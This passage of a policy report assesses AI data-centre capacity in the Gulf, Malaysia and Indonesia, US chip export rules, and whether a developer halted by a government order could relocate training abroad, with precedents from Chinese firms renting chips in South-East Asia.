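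Most of the Saudi row is ordinary cloud capacity. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain's expanded Nvidia order starts with 14 MW, about 6,000 GPUs, in the last quarter of 2026, and the other 70 MW arrives from mid-2027. Humain has raised its targets faster than it has built capacity. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* gives the company's 2030 goal as 1.9 GW, and the goal is now 3 GW. Both figures are above the middle case for all of Saudi Arabia.

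The weakest estimate in the table is the 2,000 MW for Abu Dhabi in 2030. Half of it comes from applying a 25 per cent completion rate to plans that officials are reportedly still redrawing. The high case for the end of 2028 is also optimistic, because 1,670 MW of computing would need about 2 GW with cooling, which is all of the steady supply from the country's two new power projects.

### Why the electricity forecast is so much lower

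Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* forecasts that data centres in the UAE will use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 3 in 2025. That is an average load of about 685 MW. Stargate's first gigawatt alone would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full load, not counting cooling.

The UAE's 476 MW of live data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 72 per cent of what they would use at full capacity. (The 476 MW is a late 2026 count, but the Gulf added little capacity this year.) At the same ratio, the forecast of 6 terawatt-hours corresponds to about 950 MW. The country has roughly 890 MW live or under construction, so the forecast allows for the first 200 MW of Stargate and hardly anything after it.

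Wood Mackenzie may have underestimated the size of Stargate UAE. The announcement of its forecast describes the project as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42. Groues and McCarthy's *Digital load, clean grid*, a companion article, gives the same description but adds OpenAI as a partner. The $1.5 billion figure matches a partnership between Microsoft and G42 that Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) lists separately from Stargate. Stargate's first phase costs $30 billion, and at that price per megawatt $1.5 billion would buy about 50 MW. Analysts modelling a project of that size would have had no reason to add a gigawatt to their forecast. The announcement doesn't state how many megawatts the forecast assumes, so this is an inference. Chambers repeats the forecast but warns that data centres could take a far larger share of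 demand.

The middle case would need much more electricity than Wood Mackenzie allows for. At the same 72 per cent ratio, 2,000 MW at the campus and the UAE's other sites would together use about 17 terawatt-hours in 2030. Wood Mackenzie expects the country's total demand to grow from 173 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 225 in 2040. If demand grew steadily, data centres would account for about 14 of the 17 terawatt-hours added by 2030. The forecast therefore fits the low case best, but it is weak evidence for that case if it is based on the wrong Stargate.

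Two other estimates also point below the middle case. PwC's *Data and projections*, from spring 2025, projects that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. In the table, the campus, the UAE's other sites and Saudi Arabia together reach 2.2 GW in the low case for 2030 and 4.2 GW in the middle case. PwC made its forecast around the time the campus was announced and may not have counted it. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* puts Gulf spending on AI data centres at $5 billion to $7 billion in 2026. At Stargate's cost per gigawatt, that would complete 170 to 230 MW including chips, which roughly matches the one 200 MW block that neared completion that year. Filling a gigawatt in 2027 would require a far higher rate of spending.

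### Which sites pass the thresholds

To pass the absolute threshold, a site needs about 160 MW of GB300s in one place, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Stargate's first 200 MW would pass once fully running, in early 2027 if it is on time, mid-2027 in the middle case and the end of 2027 in the low case. Batam would pass in late 2027, spring 2028 or late 2028 in the same three cases. If Stargate's 200 MW also has to cover cooling, and cooling adds a fifth to the computing load, the run would take just under 90 days and the site would still pass. If cooling adds two-fifths, the run would take about 103 days and the site would miss the threshold.

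Saudi Arabia and Johor have several times 160 MW in total, but it is spread across separate sites. The Saudi sites under way are in blocks of 100 MW or less. Four Humain projects could provide 160 MW in one place if built: the full first phase at Oxagon, a doubled Al-Saad in Riyadh, the 500 MW site for SpaceXAI and the 6 GW campus. If each had an independent 25 per cent chance of opening by 2030, the chance that at least one did would be 68 per cent. The real chance is lower, perhaps close to even, because all four rely on Humain's money and customers. In Johor, ST Telemedia's planned 166 MW campus would be just large enough if one customer took all of it. OpenAI's two Malaysian sites might also be large enough, but that depends on their size.

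The threshold may be too low by then. A training run of 2.5e27 FLOP, five times the size of Grok 4's, would need about 800 MW of GB300s to finish in 90 days. Only Abu Dhabi could host it, from early 2028 in the high case and from spring 2029 in the middle case. In the low case, no site could host it by 2030. Newer chips would reduce the power needed, and a developer willing to train for nine months would need only a third as much.

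No foreign site passes the relative threshold in any case. At the end of 2028 the largest cluster will draw 4.1 GW if power keeps doubling every year, or 2.3 GW if Microsoft's Wisconsin site is the largest. Abu Dhabi has 450 MW in the middle case, a fifth of the smaller figure. It has 1,670 MW in the high case, but about 670 MW of that belongs to the later phases, which the UAE will probably spread across the country. The high case for 2030 reaches 3 GW, but unless the UAE drops the dispersal plan, the largest single site would be the 1 GW first phase. That is less than half the size of the Wisconsin site, which would be the largest cluster in 2030 only if nobody builds a larger one after 2028.

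### The share of AI computing outside the US and China

Adding gigawatts abroad need not raise the share of the world's AI computing that sits abroad, because the US is building too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. The 2025 figure of about a tenth came from a different source, a list of known GPU clusters, so comparing the two doesn't show that the share is rising. Some of the chips in the 18 per cent may also have since been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, and it finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth passing through Malaysia.

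Regional forecasts are rare. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the US at just under 70 per cent of AI data centre capacity in 2031, China at 15 per cent, Europe at about 5 per cent and all other countries together at 11 per cent. The share outside the US and China would then be about 16 per cent, roughly what it is now.

Even that may be too high for the Gulf and Asia. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, and 11 per cent of that is about 41 GW. The gigawatt-scale projects it lists in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 GW. To reach 41 GW, all of them would have to open, along with another 17 GW that is not on the list. At the 25 per cent completion rate used here, about 6 GW of the listed capacity would open.

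The world total is also uncertain. Europe 2031's growth rates imply about 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data centres of every kind will use around 945 terawatt-hours that year, an average load of about 108 GW. That projection starts from 2024 and may be too low, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. If the 300 GW figure is right, the 6 GW in the table's middle case would be about 2 per cent of the world's AI capacity, even if all the capacity in Johor and Saudi Arabia ran AI chips.

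Two other sources fall short of a forecast. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters through 2030, but left out China for lack of information and counted some undated projects as arriving by 2030. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), SemiAnalysis expected most existing and future AI capacity to be in the US and its close partners. It wrote this before the Abu Dhabi campus, when a US export rule of January 2025 threatened projects in Malaysia, India and the Middle East.

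### What would move the forecast most

Renewed war would change the table more than anything else, because Abu Dhabi has the widest range. At the end of 2028 its low and high cases are almost 1.5 GW apart, compared with about 500 MW for Saudi Arabia and 420 MW for Johor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would leave the lifetime value of an Emirati data centre about 1.7 per cent below that of an American one, and a prolonged war 7.8 per cent below. They assume that war insurance costs 0.5 to 1 per cent of the capital cost each year. They also cite an estimate that after the fighting began the price jumped to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a $30 billion cluster would cost $1.5 billion. If prices stayed near that level, the scenarios would understate the loss in value.

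War would also undermine the estimate's rule that live capacity counts in full, since the Amazon data centres that Iran hit in March were already running. It could disrupt supplies too. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had mostly stopped by April, when Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) concluded that a long crisis could slow data centre construction and Gulf investment in AI.

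Loss of financing would hit Saudi Arabia hardest. To rely less on its shareholders, Humain is setting up a fund that aims to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to EnterpriseAM. At Stargate's cost per megawatt, that would complete about 80 MW. The company plans to sign customers first and borrow against their contracts, so a fall in demand for AI computing would stop projects before they started. Demand affects returns more than location does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5 per cent more revenue raises a data centre's lifetime value by about 8.5 per cent, against a 3.5 per cent advantage for building in the UAE instead of the US. Projects with wealthy backers face this risk too. MEED reports that the wider Stargate venture, which includes OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, halted planned sites in the UK and Norway, and that a $1 billion project by Microsoft and G42 in Kenya stalled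 in May when talks over government payment guarantees broke down.

Grid delays matter most in Johor, where the high case needs connections for another 1.2 GW of sites that are still planned. Fitch Ratings, quoted by The Independent Singapore, expects power supply, grid upgrades and equipment orders to put new projects there at risk of delay. Even where permits are not a problem, equipment is slow to arrive. Large transformers take more than two years on average to reach North American buyers, and sometimes five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In South Korea, more than half of recent grid upgrades have run late and one major line is eight years behind schedule, which is a reason to doubt that the gigawatt site in Ulsan will open early.

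The same chip supply limits every row of the table. Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's AI capacity will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because chipmakers can't get enough of the machines that print the most advanced chips. With factories near their limit, sending chips to Johor leaves fewer for Texas. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A foreign site without one of them as a customer has to compete for the rest. Abu Dhabi has Oracle, but the UAE can import advanced American chips without individual licences only until about April 2027, according to The National. In the middle case, most of the chips for the later 800 MW would ship after that.

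## Who may use the chips: export rules, operators and host governments

A developer that finds a large enough site abroad still needs the operator and the host government to agree, and Washington has a say because the chips are American. Since July 2026 the US has let a short list of organisations, including OpenAI, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Since 19 November it has required licences for deliveries to Malaysia and Indonesia, with an exemption for American companies. Both rules control deliveries of new chips much better than the use of chips already running. Washington could stop a relocated developer from expanding, but would find it harder to stop a training run of two or three months on chips already installed.

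### From country caps to a list of names

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of advanced chips, has for years required a licence to send them to about 40 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not Malaysia. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the requirement to the whole world with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted close allies and capped sales to most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia.

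The standard cap was 790 million units of total processing performance per country through 2027. This is the US government's measure of computing power, a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A GB300 does 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 40,000, so the cap would have allowed about 20,000 of them, or 44 MW. Large American cloud companies could apply to exceed the cap if they kept at least half of their AI computing in the US and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. The aim was to keep most AI data centres in the US and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also required a licence to export the weights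 of closed models trained with at least 1e26 FLOP, which is a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it along with the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. No standing licence requirement specific to model weights is now in force, but Commerce can still act against particular models, as it did against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

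After the US dropped the caps, chip exports to the Gulf still needed a licence under an older rule. In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42's allocation would fill about two-fifths of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. The approval carried security and reporting conditions, and Commerce reportedly withheld it until the UAE kept its promises to invest in the US. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

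### The July rule

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the present arrangement, which took effect on 10 July. BIS removed the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to Country Group A:5, the group of the United States' closest export-control partners. Most members of that group can receive AI chips without a licence. For the UAE alone, BIS kept the licence requirement but exempted a list of recipients.

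| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI (now SpaceXAI), with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
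| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic | Yes | May apply to join the list |

A sale is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and "all end users" are on the list. It isn't clear whether a tenant counts as an end user, which could matter to a relocating developer. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware. In November, however, it described a Chinese customer that takes more than half of a data centre's computing as the "primary" remote end user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If BIS applied the same reading in the UAE, an unlisted developer that took over most of a G42 site could bring new chips for that site back under the licence requirement,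 though chips delivered earlier would already be there.

### Whether G42 becomes an American company

BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the clause that sets G42's deadline. EnterpriseAM reported that the wording baffled American export-control lawyers, who had never seen it before. G42 might satisfy the clause by incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake to Americans, or placing its most sensitive business under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about a majority sale. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

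June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its status than to restructure G42 for it. G42 has a commercial reason to resist because it sells "sovereign AI", computing that a government can use without being subject to another country's laws. American courts can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told the same outlet that conversion would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

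Conversion would also make G42 less useful to a developer that Washington had ordered to stop, because an American G42 would have to obey the same government. An Emirati G42 could refuse, but it would then depend on BIS for more chips. Missing the April deadline would harm its supply less than the date suggests, because licence applications for the UAE start with a presumption of approval under the rule that BIS issued in November, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). That presumption would help G42 in ordinary times but would give it little protection in a dispute over an American lab that had gone abroad to evade an order to stop.

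### The November rule and chips already abroad

BIS issued the November rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 300 GB300s, which would take 60 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. In practice, Chinese companies now depend on a licence to train frontier models on covered American chips abroad.

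The rule also covers chips that left the US years ago. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS could in principle write a similar condition for data centres that host a halted American developer, but no such rule exists today.

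BIS may not have the legal power to go this far. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over computing rented through the cloud. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale points out that BIS has now claimed much of that authority anyway. The penalty is also hard to enforce against a site that needs nothing more from the US. When BIS confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, its guidance did not tell data centres to switch off chips they already had or stop anyone from servicing them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

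### Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Indonesia

Saudi Arabia has licences but no standing exemption. Washington can revoke a licence for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that Saudi access "may be ephemeral". She thinks the UAE did better partly because its defence ties with the US are closer and because a BIS officer works there with the authorities to stop smuggling. In October, Humain added 84 MW to its Nvidia deal, enough to hold about 38,000 GB300s, which is more than the entire 2025 approval. Unless Washington has since approved more, Humain needs another licence to fill that capacity.

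Malaysia had no destination-based licence requirement until 19 November, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed one on Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients based in the US are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on what it ships. Most companies can still take chips to India, Japan or South Korea without a licence, although Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that Commerce may add countries to the list.

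The change creates a new obstacle for Batam, the Indonesian site most likely to offer a single large cluster by 2028. Its developer, Firmus, is Australian, and most of its 170,000 chips have yet to arrive. Firmus will probably need licences for them unless BIS accepts American tenants as the end users. The same uncertainty applies to the two Malaysian sites that Firmus is preparing for OpenAI.

Malaysia also has its own controls. Since July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips from the country or ship them through it. Companies must also notify the authorities 30 days ahead if they suspect that a buyer will misuse the chips. The permit rule does not limit who may rent chips in Malaysia, so it would not stop a foreign developer from training in Johor, but it could stop one from moving its hardware to a third country. The government is also planning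 a law on disclosing data centres' GPUs and power use, which would help it see who has large clusters.

### Four kinds of developer

The US can put pressure on a relocated developer by withholding new chips, spare parts, software updates, engineers' help and licences, but it can't easily take back installed machines. If a tenth of a cluster's chips failed each year and the operator could not replace any, a 73-day training run would lose about 2 per cent of them, which a well-managed run could absorb. After three years the cluster would have lost 27 per cent. The real failure rate could be higher or lower, but a cut-off would still do its damage over years.

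OpenAI is a US developer that is already a tenant abroad, with contracts in Abu Dhabi and Malaysia and a place on the July list. If the US government halted its training at home, OpenAI could try to move the work to Stargate UAE. G42, the Emirati government and Oracle would all have to agree, and Oracle has to follow US orders. BIS could remove OpenAI from the list without public consultation, because export rules are exempt from the usual notice procedure. It could also forbid American suppliers to service the site.

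OpenAI's status as a US company would be a bigger problem than its supplies. A US order covering its training anywhere in the world would apply in Abu Dhabi too, so the foreign site would offer a lawful way around the order only if the order was limited to US soil. If OpenAI became an Emirati company to escape the order, it would probably lose the privileges that let it receive chips abroad, because the July list names it as a US-headquartered company and the Malaysian exemption also depends on having a US headquarters or parent.

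**A US developer that the July rule does not name**, such as Anthropic, can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. In quiet times, a company might have an answer five weeks after applying. A company that the US government had ordered to stop would be applying to that same government.

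Anthropic could also rent chips instead of importing them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all bring chips into the UAE, but as American companies they would obey an American order. Core42 might not, and no current rule appears to require a licence for it to rent installed chips to an American company. Washington would have trouble blocking such a lease unless it wrote a new rule or relied on its emergency powers over payments. But Core42 would have to find the space, and existing customers have taken nearly all of it in Abu Dhabi.

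US export rules are looser for Anthropic in Malaysia than in the UAE. The exemption for Malaysia covers every company headquartered in the US, not only eight as in the UAE, so Anthropic could send its own chips to Johor without a licence. BIS would know about the chips from the monthly reports, and Anthropic would still have to find an empty hall with enough power.

**A developer from another country.** If Paris or Brussels halted training at a French company such as Mistral, Washington might not object to the company moving its training abroad. Mistral would need a US licence to import chips into the UAE, though approval would be presumed, and since November it would need one for Malaysia as well. It could instead rent from an operator that already had chips. It might also find Emirati money, because MGX is an investor in a data centre near Paris where Mistral will be the anchor tenant.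 Washington could still refuse the licence, but it would have less reason to, and it could not use American company law against a French firm.

A Chinese developer would have the hardest time. Opening an office in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia would make no difference (Mondaq, 2026), because the licence requirement follows the headquarters of the ultimate parent. Beijing would have to let the company leave, and BIS would have to license anything above about 300 GB300s. A host could give it access to American chips without a licence, but the host would risk losing its own supply.

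**A new company founded abroad by former staff.** An order against OpenAI or Anthropic would bind the company but might not stop its researchers from resigning and starting a new one in Abu Dhabi. They would need visas, a funder and an operator willing to take a customer with no track record, all of which the Emirati government could provide. But it could not simply buy the chips for them, because the exemption for its agencies does not cover contractors or grantees. The new company would need a licence or would have to rent from G42.

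Washington could restrict people as well as chips. According to Covington, BIS already warns Americans that they may need a licence to help train models for Chinese companies, wherever the work takes place, if they know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. To enforce a halt, the government could write a broader rule for former employees of the halted lab, but it would have more difficulty with foreign nationals who had already left the US. The founders of a new company could not lawfully take their old employer's weights, so they would have to train a model from scratch, relying mainly on their own knowledge. A new company is therefore the hardest of the four for Washington to stop by an order against a developer, but it would start with the least computing power.

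### Whether a host would defy Washington

The UAE has reasons to take in a halted developer. It hopes to become a major centre of AI alongside the US and China, but it is short of AI workers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, against nearly 70 per cent in the US. The UAE also owns parts of the companies that might need shelter. Its investment firm MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and helped to lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February. If a halt destroyed much of the value of one of these companies, Abu Dhabi would share the loss.

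The stakes would not give Abu Dhabi control of a lab, however. No Gulf investor holds as much as 5 per cent of Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM's report on the company's filing for a stock market listing. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion that existing investors expect, each stake would be worth less than about $88 billion. MGX has also invested in rival labs. If it protected one, it could lose influence over the others or access to them, and those labs all depend on goodwill in Washington.

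The UAE's military dependence on the US is a stronger reason for it to refuse to host a lab that the president had ordered to stop. American forces are based beside the AI campus, and Iran has attacked the UAE this year. The US named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the July rule gave its armed forces easier access to American military equipment. A president could reconsider all of this military support if the UAE took the lab in.

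The UAE's need for chips also gives it a reason to cooperate with Washington. If it gave all of Stargate's first 200 MW to a developer that Washington wanted to halt, it would risk the chip supply for the other 4,800 MW of the campus, 24 times as much capacity. In the November rule, BIS listed measures it might take against countries that tolerate evasion by Chinese customers, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status. The United States could use the same measures against a country that sheltered an American lab.

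The UAE has some leverage in return. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington, and EnterpriseAM argues that Gulf money in American labs gives the administration a strong reason to keep allowing chip exports. This leverage might secure good terms for G42 in April. It would probably do less to protect a lab under a halt, because the other labs would benefit from losing a competitor.

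Abu Dhabi therefore looks unlikely to defy Washington openly, but delay is easier to imagine. The November rule gave foreign data centres 90 days to obtain licences for work they were already doing. If Washington gave the UAE the same 90 days to remove a halted developer, the developer could finish a repeat of Grok 4's training run, which would take 73 days on Stargate's first 200 MW. Its software would have to be running there already, which might be true of a long-standing tenant but not of a newcomer.

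Malaysia depends less on the US for its defence. It hosts no American bases, and China is its largest trading partner. It has tried to work with both powers without choosing between them, sometimes with visible difficulty. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

This balancing does not make Malaysia more likely to shelter an American lab. Its data centre industry runs largely on American chips and, in many buildings, serves American customers. American import restrictions would also hurt its economy, which depends on electronics exports. A halted lab would offer Malaysia little that its current tenants do not, and sheltering one would force the choice that Malaysia has tried to avoid. Malaysia would have more reason to take a risk for a Chinese developer because of its trade with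 China, but BIS is now watching for such customers.

### Do the exports extend American control or weaken it?

Supporters argue that the exports tie the Gulf to the US. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, told EnterpriseAM that the region is making itself "an integral part of America's global compute footprint", and he sees American cloud companies and the Gulf as locked in to each other. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, makes a related case in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). On this view, a host that uses American chips and software and has American tenants must keep the US government satisfied in order to expand, an incentive that a country without American chips would lack.

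The best reply is that the July rule gave up the licensing power that made this dependence useful. Licences let Commerce attach conditions to each shipment, ask how the buyer used the chips and refuse the next order. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without those conditions, so the US has less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf. It also warns that protecting model weights from theft may become harder. The dependence also weakens once a host has enough chips for its purpose, which may be quite soon if that purpose is a single training run.

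Just Security argued in July, as part of its case against the exports, that China could rent computing in the UAE once licences no longer forbade it. The November rule has since closed much of that gap. It applies equally to G42 and the American companies on the list, and it covers chips that have already arrived. G42's exemption also expires in April unless BIS acts. Washington has thus recovered some of the control it gave up, but it still has to detect violations inside foreign buildings and may have to defend its authority in court.

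Domestic politics could also change the policy again. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether a $500 million Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, influenced the chip approvals. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A developer that planned to move training abroad under today's exemptions would be relying on a policy that Washington has changed repeatedly in two years.

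On relocation, the supporters have the better argument over several years, because a host that wants to stay near the frontier needs a steady supply of new chips. But a developer needs only a few months to finish one run, and over that period the critics are closer to the truth, because a cluster that already has its chips needs very little from Washington.

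## When computing has moved abroad before

No frontier developer has yet moved its training abroad to escape an order to stop. The nearest precedents are the Chinese AI companies that train on rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia because they can't buy them at home, and the bitcoin miners whom China shut down in 2021. The Chinese companies and their suppliers took from about a month to more than a year to put a few thousand chips in place. Bitcoin mining worldwide regained its lost computing power in about six months, but much of that power had come back inside China. Neither group had to find the roughly 73,000 linked chips a developer would need to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days.

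### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

The United States has kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since October 2022, and data centres in South-East Asia have since rented more and more computing to Chinese customers. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that these rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The US rule of November 2026 may keep the share below both figures.

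The practice became widely known in June 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with their data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. The Malaysian government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in the region. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said such training had risen steadily since April, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, the chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

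That shift took no more than seven months, but ByteDance had a head start. It had been renting Nvidia H100s in Malaysia since February 2025, two months before the restriction, and it keeps a large AI team in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. DeepSeek kept training inside China because it had stocked up on enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. Companies seem to have gone abroad only for the computing they could not get at home.

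### How long the deals took

Three deals have enough public dates to show how long such arrangements take. The last column of the table assumes that each chip is equivalent to a GB300, since the chips do 16-bit arithmetic at about the same speed, and that training achieves 35 per cent of peak speed.

| Deal | Chips | Reported timing | Days to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 | Purchase agreed in July 2025, servers arrived in August | about 1,320 |
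| Indosat and INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | Servers sold in mid-2024, being installed in October 2025 | about 2,870 |
| Aolani and ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | Smaller lease from February 2025, this cluster planned a year or so later | about 184 |

Datasection, a Japanese company, was the fastest. It bought its Osaka chips for $272 million, relying on a three-year customer contract worth $406 million, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Wccftech quotes the Financial Times as reporting, from people familiar with the matter, that the customer is Tencent, working through a third party. Datasection has never named the customer, citing confidentiality (w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*). The contract works out at about $3.10 per chip per hour, close to the $3 implied by Firmus's contracts for Batam, so the customer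 does not seem to have paid much extra for speed. Nobody has published when the talks began or when the cluster was ready to train, but the process must have taken longer than the month between purchase and delivery.

The Jakarta deal was slower. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, spent about $100 million on 32 racks of servers only after INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had signed up to use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The technology site Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, more than a year before Indosat was installing the servers. Nvidia had announced the Blackwell chips only in March 2024, so part of the delay was probably the wait for them to be made.

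Of the three, only ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023, approaches frontier scale. The cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, and Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware when the Wall Street Journal reported the plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani's hardware would have to grow about 25-fold. There seems to be no public confirmation that the full cluster is running. Even the full cluster would have only half the chips needed to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days.

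In Osaka and Jakarta, the operators committed money to chips only once they had a customer. The Chinese companies found operators with power and space who were willing to order chips for them, rather than finished clusters standing empty, and Nvidia was free to deliver the chips. A developer leaving the US could look for the same kind of operator, but it would depend on new deliveries just when Washington had the most reason to block them.

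Existing data-centre space has also passed from one customer to another. Early in 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital controls, told its lenders that it was transferring 68.4 MW in Malaysia from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to Zenlayer of Los Angeles. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed* relays this from Bloomberg, whose sources said the operator acted after US officials began investigating Megaspeed's ownership. Megaspeed denies any illegal trade in chips. 68.4 MW of GB300s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 215 days.

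More such space may become available after mid-February, when the November rule will require data centres with large Chinese customers to have a US licence. ByteDance alone was expected to have 960 MW of planned capacity in Johor by 2027, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, citing DigiTimes. Not all of that would go to American tenants, because much of it may not use restricted chips, and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what users see in an app.

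### How the governments responded

Seventeen months passed between the first major report of Chinese training in Malaysia and the US rule against it. During that time Malaysia let Chinese companies keep renting chips there and knew little about which ones did. In late November 2026 the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bound most operators, and that operators who only rent out space may not know who uses the computing.

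Malaysia complied quickly after the US acted. On 24 November the US put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and the ministry had operators told not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). By 30 November, 11 days after the US rule took effect, the government had told operators using advanced chips to follow it. Nvidia had also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

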